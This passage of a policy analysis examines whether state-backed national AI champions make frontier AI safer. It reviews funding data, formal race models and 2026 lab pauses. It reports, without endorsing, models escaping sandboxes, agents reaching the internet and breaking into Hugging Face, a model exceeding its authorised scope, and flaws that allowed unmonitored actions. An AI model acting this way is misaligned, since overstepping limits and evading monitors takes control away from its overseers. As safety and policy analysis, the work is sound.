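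Schwarz Group had promised $600 million six months before Canada announced its share, so its promise was not simply a response to Canadian funding. But the Canadian and German governments both supported the merger in April, and Germany planned to be a major customer and to favor sovereign AI in its purchases. Schwarz Group may well have counted on this support.

Germany also plans to buy a stake for a symbolic €1. In exchange it gets guarantees on jobs, research and investment in Germany, similar to those a golden share would provide. *Bund prüft größere Beteiligung an KI-Anbieter Cohere* cites a Spiegel report that a confidential €4 billion item in the 2027 budget could pay for a larger stake. Earlier reports had linked that money to the nuclear company Urenco.

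### Entrants and exits on private money

xAI went from its founding to first place on the Artificial Analysis index in a little over two years. Grok 4 came out on July 9, 2025, and the Defense Department awarded xAI its contract five days later, too late to have helped. Funds owned by Qatar and Oman had joined a $6 billion round in December 2024, but as minority investors among many private ones. Anthropic had taken first place on Chatbot Arena in March 2024, mostly with money from Amazon, Google and venture investors.

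A developer can leave the frontier without any state involvement, as Inflection did. It had raised about $1.5 billion privately, and in March 2024 it reported that its newest model's average performance was within about 6 percent of GPT-4's. Twelve days later, its founders left for Microsoft. The United States had no champion program at the time, so some exits will happen whatever governments do.

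### Entries and exits since 2022

The table gives each developer's first general-purpose model, its best standing and the three tests. Comparisons before 2025 are rough because they use the rankings of the time. A dash means there was no significant public money to test.

| Developer | Entered (and left) | Best standing | Public money first? | Large next to private money? | Similar firms did as well without it? |
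|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 2023 | First among open models, below GPT-4, September 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes, Meta |
| Humain | 2025 | Never near the frontier | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Sarvam | 2024 | Over a year behind, February 2026 | Yes | 9 to 90 percent of the total | None in India |
| Apertus | 2025 | Over a year behind, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, Ai2 |
| Aleph Alpha | 2022 (left 2024) | About level with GPT-3, 2022 | Contracts only | No | Yes, Cohere |
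| Cohere | 2021 | Level with the original GPT-4, April 2024 | No | — | — |
| Mistral | 2023 | Second to GPT-4 by its own account, February 2024 | Yes | No | Yes, Cohere |
| Z.ai | 2022 | Within 10 points, July 2026 | Yes | About a third before listing | Yes, Moonshot |
| Moonshot | 2023 | Within 5 points, July 2026 | None large known | — | — |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Close to OpenAI's best released model, January 2025 | None known | — | — |
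| Motif | 2025 | 16 points behind, August 2026 | Yes | Probably | None in South Korea |
| Anthropic | 2023 | First, March 2024 and later | No | — | — |
| xAI | 2023 | First, July 2025 | Foreign state funds | No | Yes, Anthropic |
| Inflection | 2023 (left 2024) | Close to GPT-4 by its own account, March 2024 | No | — | — |

Seven developers received money from their own government before their best result. Of these, only Z.ai clearly reached the frontier at a cut-off of 15 points, though Mistral arguably did in early 2024. Four of the developers that had not received such money by then (Anthropic, xAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek) also clearly reached it.

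This comparison makes private funding look more effective than it is. Tables like this usually omit private startups that fail early, while governments announce the developers they back from the start. Governments also tend to step in where private investors haven't, in countries with less capital and fewer experienced researchers. State funds now invest in the leading developers too. Singapore's GIC co-led a $30 billion round for Anthropic in February 2026, nearly two years after Anthropic first led a major ranking.

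### Fewer developers, or more?

If champions drive out rivals, developers should leave the frontier after a government backs one of their competitors. This did not happen among well-funded developers in the United States. None of the other four large ones quit after the Stargate announcement, and Inflection had left ten months before it. Aleph Alpha is the best candidate for a firm displaced by a foreign champion, because it gave up large models while Mistral was growing. But nearly all of Mistral's money was private, and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, had doubts about the business of European language models that would have applied without Mistral.

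This evidence against the hypothesis is fairly weak, since no government has yet given a leading developer enough support to raise the cost of keeping up for everyone else. The Cohere merger, which two governments supported, did reduce the number of AI companies by one. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said that "a global AI champion will emerge", according to NewsBreak's *Germany investing symbolic €1 stake in Canadian AI firm Cohere*. The number of frontier developers stayed the same, because neither company was near the frontier.

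India comes closest to concentration at the national level. Sarvam received 87 percent of the year's funding for Indian-language AI startups, so the effective number of recipients was at most about 1.3. Its competitors are still in business, though they may struggle to pay for large models.

The opposite hypothesis, that state support multiplies developers, would fail if supported developers stayed far behind while the newcomers at the frontier relied on private money. This nearly happened at the world level. Of the six developers above 50 points on the index in mid-July 2026, only Z.ai had received a large part of its capital from public investors at home. None of the five developers within 15 points of the leader at the end of October had. State ownership and grants therefore accounted for at most one of July's six frontier developers, and perhaps none, because Moonshot did better than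 Z.ai on private money.

The evidence that state support increased the number of developers is much stronger below the frontier. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland each have a developer that would almost certainly not exist without the state. India's would probably still exist, but would be smaller. Fortune (2026) also counts Israel among the countries trying to build their own AI as an alternative to American and Chinese technology. As of October 2026, none of these countries had a frontier developer.

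Canada's new funding for Cohere and South Korea's funding for its frontier program are too recent to have had an effect. If either country's developer comes within 15 points of the frontier by the end of 2028 while Mistral, which is mostly privately funded, stays 30 points behind, that would be the best evidence yet that a state can add a frontier developer. If both developers remain far behind, governments will have spent several billion dollars to add suppliers for their own markets.

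## What the formal models say about rivals, leads and safety

Premise 4 of the champion argument is that having fewer rivals or a longer lead allows more safety work. Researchers have examined this with mathematical models of a race, which can show whether the premise follows from particular assumptions about what developers want and know. Every risk figure below is the result of assumed numbers, because the models can't measure how real developers behave.

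### Safety and the leader's lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model of several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

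Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity" toward rivals. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities, and the strongest is ahead of the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning is therefore worth at most about s − Δ to the second team. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader succeeds with probability s. The second team stays behind as long as

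(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety level it can without losing, which is its lead divided by enmity (Δ/e), up to a maximum of 1. At enmity 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 percent chance of disaster.

If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and µ, the expected gap between the top two of n teams is µ/(n + 1). As long as µ is no larger than e, expected safety is therefore

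E[s] = µ/(e(n + 1))

When µ and e both equal 1, this is 1/(n + 1), or about 0.33 for two teams and 0.17 for five. The paper's formula for the probability of disaster, 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), gives 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. Extra teams make this race more dangerous because they make it more likely that one is close behind the leader.

### A subsidy for the leader or the follower

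Armstrong and colleagues don't include subsidies, but one is easy to add to their rule. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 and enmity 1, so the leader's safety is 0.2. A government that adds 0.1 to the leader's capability raises safety to 0.3. Adding 0.1 to the follower's capability instead lowers safety to 0.1, and adding 0.2 ties the teams and lowers safety to zero.

A subsidy of 0.5 would put the follower ahead by 0.3 and raise safety to 0.3. In general, helping the follower makes the race safer only if the subsidy is more than twice the original lead.

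The next table averages over all capabilities between 0 and 1, with enmity set to 1. The government sees the ranking before it pays, and the teams know about the subsidy when they choose their safety levels.

| Subsidy | Expected safety, two teams | Expected safety, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 for the leader | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 for the second team | 0.25 | 0.11 |

In this model, premise 4 holds for a longer lead as well as for fewer rivals, but the subsidized leader among five teams is still less safe than an unsubsidized leader with one rival.

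### Enmity and information

Reducing enmity can help more than a modest subsidy. With two teams, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises expected safety from 0.33 to 0.58. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise by developers to share extremely large profits, which would make losing less bad.

Under the payoff formula in that paper, each of the two teams has an expected payoff of 0.17 at enmity 1 and 0.44 at enmity 0.5. Part of this gain follows by definition, because a team with less enmity minds less if the other team wins. Even if safety stayed at 0.33, the expected payoff would rise to 0.25. The rest comes from the lower risk of disaster.

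Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about teams' capabilities can increase the danger. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, expected safety is 0.5 for two teams and 0.2 for five. A team that doesn't know whether a rival is close behind has less reason to skimp on safety.

More rivals can lower the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability. If capability matters a great deal (µ = 5) and enmity is 0.5, the formulas give a 3 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams cut corners here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

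### Compute prices and the safety tax

A developer's capability is fixed in that model, but governments can change it by making compute cheaper. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each developer buy compute and divide it between performance and safety:

p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

Here X_p and X_s are the compute used for performance and safety. A and B measure how productive that compute is, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow as compute increases. The chance that a developer avoids causing a disaster is s/(1 + s), and its chance of winning is its share of total performance.

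The number θ is the safety tax, the extra cost of making a more capable system safe. If θ is positive, better performance makes safety harder to achieve. θ could be close to zero or negative for a product such as a self-driving car, which customers won't buy unless it is safe.

Cheaper compute lets a developer spend more on both performance and safety. If it multiplies both amounts by c, it multiplies s by

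c^(α − θβ)

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and s starts at 4, which means an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster. Doubling both amounts raises that chance to 83 percent if θ is 0.5 but lowers it to 77 percent if θ is 1.5. The threshold is θ = α/β, which is 1 in this example. Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold when identical developers can also change how they split their compute, with cheaper compute for everyone making the race safer if θ is below it and more dangerous if θ is above it.

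A program that lowers compute prices for every frontier developer could therefore do good or harm. Jensen and colleagues cite some evidence that safety improves with compute on certain benchmarks, but nobody has a reliable estimate of θ for frontier models.

### Why a small subsidy can do harm

The effect of subsidizing only one developer depends on the size of the subsidy. Unless the safety tax is low, a modest discount on compute reduces safety, because the recipient increases performance faster than safety and its rival can still compete. With a large enough discount, the rival has almost no chance of winning. The recipient can then use its cheap compute for safety without giving up its lead, and the chance of avoiding disaster approaches 100 percent.

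This result supports the champion argument only when subsidies are very large. It also relies on a prize of fixed size, so a developer gains nothing from better performance once it is sure to win. Real developers can earn more from a better model even without a rival, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't strictly hold in that case.

The effect on safety of a smaller subsidy, such as one that halves the price of compute, depends on who gets it. When only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the developer that is better at producing performance is safer than helping its rival, provided θ is above −1. But if the safety tax is high, giving no subsidy is safer still. When either developer can cause a disaster and the safety tax is low, it is safer to help the less productive developer, because helping the more productive one would widen the gap and push the less productive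 one to cut corners on safety.

Jensen and colleagues find that a government should subsidize the more careful developer if that developer is much more careful and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the difference between the developers is small, subsidizing the more careful one often reduces safety. They call a developer careful if it thinks safety is expensive to achieve, because a developer that thinks safety is almost free won't spend much of a subsidy on it.

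The intuition can also fail if "careful" means that a developer expects a disaster to harm it more. Such a developer will keep its precautions even when it is behind, whereas a reckless one will cut them to catch up. Giving the reckless developer a comfortable lead can therefore be safer. A government would need to know why one developer seems more careful than another, not just how much more careful it seems.

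Jensen and colleagues reached these conclusions by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of assumed values. They call the results robust observations about the model, not mathematical proofs. The AI developers in the model can't enter or leave the race, so a rival facing a heavily subsidized leader becomes weak instead of dropping out.

### Fragmentation and speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. In the model, if a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, more of the pool goes to speed, and AGI is more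 dangerous when it arrives.

A firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level, which depends on the values put into the model. Firms keep racing above that level, even though achieving AGI then has a negative expected value for them. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can do more safety work, while above it they can make AGI less safe. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, quotes Dziuda as favoring policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

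That combination is close to the argument for national champions, but the model also gives a reason to add a developer. A public project that puts safety ahead of speed can improve the outcome and lead private firms to behave more cautiously. This effect depends on how the new developer behaves, so a national champion that has to catch up quickly to justify its funding wouldn't have it.

### Two firms that can watch each other

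The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can change speed at any time, whereas developers in the models above don't adjust their plans as they see what rivals do. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a constant rate g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. When the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

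In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing firms, a firm's progress raises its own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. The paper compares racing, in which both firms always move at top speed, with pacing, in which a leading firm can slow down and firms that are level can stay at the safety threshold. The result depends on λ, a rate that summarizes the disaster risk of racing from the threshold.

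| Disaster risk | Stable behavior |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.9, both racing and pacing are stable. For each dollar a year that a firm earns at the start, its expected future profits are worth 40 cents if two level firms both pace and 34 cents if they both race, so each would rather they both pace. But in a version where one firm starts slightly ahead and its rival keeps racing, the leader would get 33.96 cents by slowing down and 34.48 cents by racing, so it races too.

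In this model, if the leading firm waits at the safety threshold, the follower catches up, and then both move forward with the threshold. The leader accepts losing its lead only because it expects the follower to slow down too. If safety is too far behind, even a firm with a lead never stops racing, because waiting would take too long and the danger would continue in the meantime.

A government could support safety research instead of a particular firm. If the disaster risk is the same at every distance above the threshold, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the two cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4. At a risk of 0.9, racing would no longer be stable.

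Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm can hide its progress for a time L, it can race and build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track a developer's unreleased models could shorten that delay.

### Prizes and shared hazard

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race among several developers, with estimates in months and probabilities. The race starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its compute to devote to capability research. Finishing earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of every developer.

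The starting figures for three racing developers are assumptions. Gan takes a duration of 18 months and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes the developers spend half their compute on research, then works out how strongly the prize must reward speed to make them do so. The other rows in the table follow from the model.

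| Case | Compute spent on research | Duration in months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing developers | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three under a common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Three under a common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

A common rule here means the single research share that is best for all the developers together. It slows them greatly because each one then takes account of the danger to the others and can't gain on them by speeding up. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if this reduces total hazard (the monthly risk rates added together) by at least

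Nr + κ(N − 1)π

In this formula, N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the value of a head start in the contest, and π is the prize's share of what the developers stand to gain. For three developers, the formula gives 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.083, whereas under a common rule a reduction of 0.0025 is enough.

Removing one of three racing developers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent. A common rule for all three lowers it much further. These comparisons assume that the total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each developer instead adds its own fixed hazard, developers may do less research as their number grows, but the overall risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

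A state-backed developer that slowed down alone would achieve only part of the benefit of a common rule that binds all three developers. If one of the three adopts the rule's research share, its rivals cut their own research shares from 50 to 35 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the improvement from binding all three. Requiring every developer to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute still leaves a 54 percent risk of catastrophe, because they respond by speeding up.

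In the model, a larger prize for finishing first makes catastrophe more likely. The chance of catastrophe drops to 49 percent if the prize's share of the developers' possible gains falls from 50 to 25 percent, and increases to 81 percent if the share rises to 75 percent. A government that promises large contracts to whichever developer finishes first therefore adds to the pressure to race, even if it hopes the winner will be careful.

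The percentages depend heavily on Gan's starting figures. With an initial risk of 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent, so there is far less to gain. If the race normally takes less than about 13 months, no prize in the model would lead developers to spend half of their compute on research. Gan compares developers that start level, so the model doesn't show what a state-backed leader would do with a year's head start.

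### Why the models disagree

The models differ in who suffers from a disaster, whether developers can respond to each other, and how they treat entry.

| Model | Who bears a disaster | Rivals' responses | Number of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | All teams | Choose safety once | Fixed in each race |
| Jensen and colleagues | All developers, each at its own cost | Choose spending once | Fixed, with no exit |
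| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | All firms, even those that drop out | Adjust to competition and credible commitments | Varied, with a possible public entrant |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Both firms | Can change speed at any time | Two |
| Gan | All developers | Choose a research share once | Fixed in each race |

Developers share the loss from a disaster in all of these models, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a larger loss does not deter them from racing. A developer faces the same catastrophe whether it or a rival moves first, so the size of the loss doesn't affect its decision about when to deploy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, sufficiently high risk does stop racing, because the leading firm can reduce the danger to itself by slowing down. Neither model includes the harm to people outside the companies, which a government would presumably count.

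The value of information about rivals' progress also depends on whether developers can respond to it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close encourages them to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can punish a rival that speeds up, so seeing each other's progress lets them trust each other more.

Close competition can be safe if no developer can pull ahead. In the first model, a leader tied with a rival chooses zero safety because cutting precautions slightly would win the race. Gan instead considers developers that publish every capability finding immediately. None of them can gain a lead, so they slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, developers would publish late or keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use what they published.

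Weaker rivalry doesn't always help either. Lower enmity makes Armstrong and colleagues' race safer. But in Fudenberg and Koh's example, if the risk is constant above the threshold, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises the risk needed to make pacing possible from 0.5 to 0.75. With a lower β, each firm's progress does less damage to the other's profit, so the firms gain more from advancing together.

Competition can also produce too few developers. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may deploy AI too early to gain the advantage of moving first, but may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experience. A national champion that enters early could give others useful information, though it would bear the risk of going first.

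None of these models includes a foreign government that responds to one state's subsidy with its own, but Armstrong and colleagues' formula can illustrate the possible effect of such a response. With two teams, a subsidy of 0.1 for the leader raises expected safety from 0.33 to 0.43. If the subsidy leads another state to add a team that is as strong on average as the first two, expected safety falls to 0.35, and with two such entrants it falls to 0.30, lower than before the subsidy. An entrant that never rises above third place has no effect, because the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team.

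## Would a state-backed leader spend its lead on safety?

A developer can use a lead for safety only if it has one, chooses to slow down, and has a government that lets it. No government has yet given a developer a clear lead, so the evidence comes from companies that took the lead mainly with private money. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic ranked first and was in court against its own government.

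### How much time the leader has

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on November 30 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Released models were similarly close in mid-October, when four American developers were within three months of the best model.

The closest Chinese developers were about four months behind at that time. That estimate could easily be wrong by a few months in either direction, because the benchmarks keep changing and leave out unreleased models.

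If a leader pauses while its followers continue at the same speed, its lead shrinks by the length of the pause. A leader that is three months ahead and stops for six weeks has about half its lead left. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for an extra year or two. A company acting alone would need a lead of one to two years to provide that much time, which is four to eight times the three-month lead in this example.

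### Why companies slowed down in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs before building more powerful models. The earlier policy had promised a pause if the safeguards fell short. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change supports the idea that a lead affects whether a company will pause, but it doesn't show that a company with a long lead would do so.

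Companies did slow down several times that year.

| Action | Length | Immediate reason | Ranking around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses frontier training, August | Two weeks for some training | A model escaped its test environment | Close behind Anthropic |
| OpenAI pauses again, September | 11 days | A model gained limited internet access | Level with Anthropic early in the month |
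| OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | No new date known | The model exceeded its authority in tests | Close behind Anthropic |
| Anthropic delays training a new model, November | At least six weeks | Better safeguards | First, by less than 5 points |

Accidents explain the first two pauses better than a lead does. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. In July, the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until October 1 after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, The Straits Times, 2026).

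OpenAI used those 11 days for safety work. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's finding that agents could escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI then patched software and tightened network restrictions. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

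In October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have exploited to take hundreds of unmonitored actions. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Even a short pause can evidently be useful, but 11 days is a small delay when rivals are months apart. We can't tell from OpenAI's behavior whether it would accept a delay long enough to lose its place.

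Ordinary commercial caution could explain the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Customers would not want such a model. A company can also cancel a release while continuing its research.

Anthropic's six-week delay is the best evidence for the champion argument, because the company was in the lead and no particular accident seems to have forced the delay. But Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" in such a close race. If the nearest rival was two months behind, the delay would use up about 70 percent of the lead. Amodei announced the delay two weeks after Anthropic's stock-market listing and four weeks after an election that made AI safety laws more likely. OpenAI had also recently delayed its own work, so Anthropic had less to lose by doing the same.

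A longer lead would remove only part of the cost of delaying a release. Suppose a new model would add $10 billion a year to a developer's revenue. Holding it back for six weeks would cost about $1.2 billion in sales even if the developer had no rival. A state-backed monopoly would have to accept that loss, or its government would have to cover it.

### Outside pressure and rivals' promises

Outside pressure can make a developer more careful whether or not it is ahead of its competitors. In November, California sued OpenAI over what it called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". That same week, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes the agreements to political pressure. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that nobody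 was forcing the company to sign them. Four agreements probably took more than a few days to negotiate, so the lawsuit can't be the whole explanation.

Competition played a part too. Anthropic had promised in September to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. According to thezvi, the November agreements fall short of that pledge. Apollo, for example, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models and training data. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavorable. This is still more scrutiny than OpenAI had agreed to before Anthropic's promise, and a lone national champion would have no rival to match.

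### What Washington asks of developers

The American government mainly wants its developers to stay ahead. President Trump has said that regulation should not stifle AI development, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. In October he named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as technically capable adversaries and said, "We need to stay ahead of them" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage*).

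Clayton also wants the government to be "the cop on the beat" without "holding people back from making these developments", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). His task force is considering whether developers should have to report security breaches and hacking incidents. The task force's report, due around the start of February 2027, will also cover the harm that excessive regulation could cause.

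None of this amounts to a ban on pausing. The administration doesn't seem to have tried to prevent OpenAI's pauses, and its export order took Anthropic's best models off the market in June. The administration is evidently willing to slow a developer over a specific security danger. A state-backed developer that asked for a year to do research, without an accident to justify it, would probably have a harder time persuading officials who talk about winning a race.

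The administration's main safety policy is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on September 29 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, especially for abilities in hacking, biology and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes problems.
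3. An independent auditor or evaluator tests the safeguards.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees repairs.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The government doesn't appoint the auditors, and there is no common test. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the text as saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

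On December 3 the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. Each will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by that January date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company would not break the law by missing a deadline. The accord provides no money or contracts that the government could withhold, and it includes no request that anyone slow down.

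The U.S. government has little capacity to check the companies' work itself. Its center for testing AI models gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The center has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Critics fear that the arrangement will let politics influence safety findings, while others hope it will bring the center more attention and money.

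Congress may ask for more. Democrats will hold majorities in both houses from January, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Amodei wants lawmakers to let the government halt development of a model that has become too powerful to contain easily. He also proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones.

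A waiting period that binds every American developer would remove much of the need for a lead over domestic rivals, since none of them could use the time to get ahead. Chinese developers could still catch up. If they were four months behind and ignored the rule, a complete stop of 60 to 90 days would use up half to three-quarters of the American lead. The proposal would use up less of it, because developers could continue other work while they waited. Amodei also supports three bills to tighten controls on exports of chips and other advanced technology, which would protect the lead by slowing foreign competitors instead of subsidizing a national champion.

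### One Western project or several

The most extreme way to create a champion is to put all of a country's frontier development into one project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson analyze this option in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. They imagine the US government merging the existing projects or closing all but the leading one.

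Hadshar and Davidson expect less racing at home, but perhaps not much less, because teams inside one project could still compete with each other and regulation could restrain racing between separate companies. Rivals also have reasons to examine each other's systems, publish safety research and offer safer products. Hadshar and Davidson call this a race to the top, and the competing promises about outside evaluators are a small example.

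The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling American computing power would speed up the project and might give it a longer lead, so it could slow down later. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the five largest American developers together had about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, and at that rate it would have reached the combined total in about ten months. A merger would therefore bring roughly ten months of growth at once, or less if the project still needed some of the compute to serve customers.

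Several things could cancel this gain. China might combine its own developers, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow the American project, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A single project might have more bureaucracy and fewer new ideas. And if a government justified the merger as a way to beat China, its leaders might find it politically harder to pause when it mattered most, even with a longer lead. The same could happen with any champion whose backers talk mainly about winning.

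One reader of the analysis replied that a merger would greatly slow AI progress, and that this was the most important consideration. The reader cited fusion energy research, where most government money went to one large design. Another asked whether the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had been slow because the government ran it. The first reader answered that almost nobody in the West had been working on a bomb before, so that project started a new field instead of merging existing efforts. Davidson accepted that slower progress could count in favor of centralizing, but he didn't want progress to slow because bureaucracy made the work less competent.

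### Protecting the lead from theft

A rival can also remove a lead by stealing the model's weights. Suppose four projects each have a 10 percent chance of losing their weights in a year, independently of each other. The chance that thieves succeed at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.1)⁴ ≈ 34 percent.

With one equally well-protected project, the chance of a theft is 10 percent. If a theft wipes out a four-month lead, the expected lead is about 2.6 months with four projects and 3.6 with one. These numbers are all invented, and thieves would gain less from a project that was behind. Another reader similarly objected to Hadshar and Davidson that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them.

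But a merger would change the chance of theft. A single project would have more money and closer government help, while spies would have a stronger reason to attack it and to start earlier. In the example, one project is worse than four if its yearly risk of theft exceeds 34 percent. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would do more to keep weights from weaker thieves than from China, which would have the resources and motive to try harder. They also think the government could, in principle, provide or require strong security at several companies.

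Staff can also be a security risk. In October, prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in an office used for highly confidential meetings. A merged project would not necessarily have fewer employees or offices than the companies it replaced, so merging them might not reduce this risk.

### Who would control a single project

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralizing AI development would probably do more harm than good, because it would give a few people too much power. A centralized project would own more resources than any company does now, and outsiders would have less access to the best AI. The project would also work more closely with the president and the rest of the executive branch, so fewer independent institutions would be able to resist either the project or the executive branch.

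Hadshar and Davidson's most serious worry is a coup. Someone could secretly train the project's models to favor a small group, and without competing companies, fewer experts outside the project could expose it. The government could require the project to let other firms adapt and sell its models, and could limit the project's legal powers. Hadshar and Davidson doubt these rules would last, because a project that has become powerful enough might ignore them. With several companies, competition gives each one a reason to sell access and expose the others' misconduct.

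One reader argued that if AI is likely to escape human control, how careful the first project is matters more than who runs it. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, which is lower than many of their colleagues' estimates. Someone with a much higher estimate could accept everything they say about power and still prefer a single project, if it would be more careful.

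A different reader feared that the president would appoint a project leader who neither understood nor cared about the danger. Such an appointee would do less damage if there were other developers.

### The case for a monopoly

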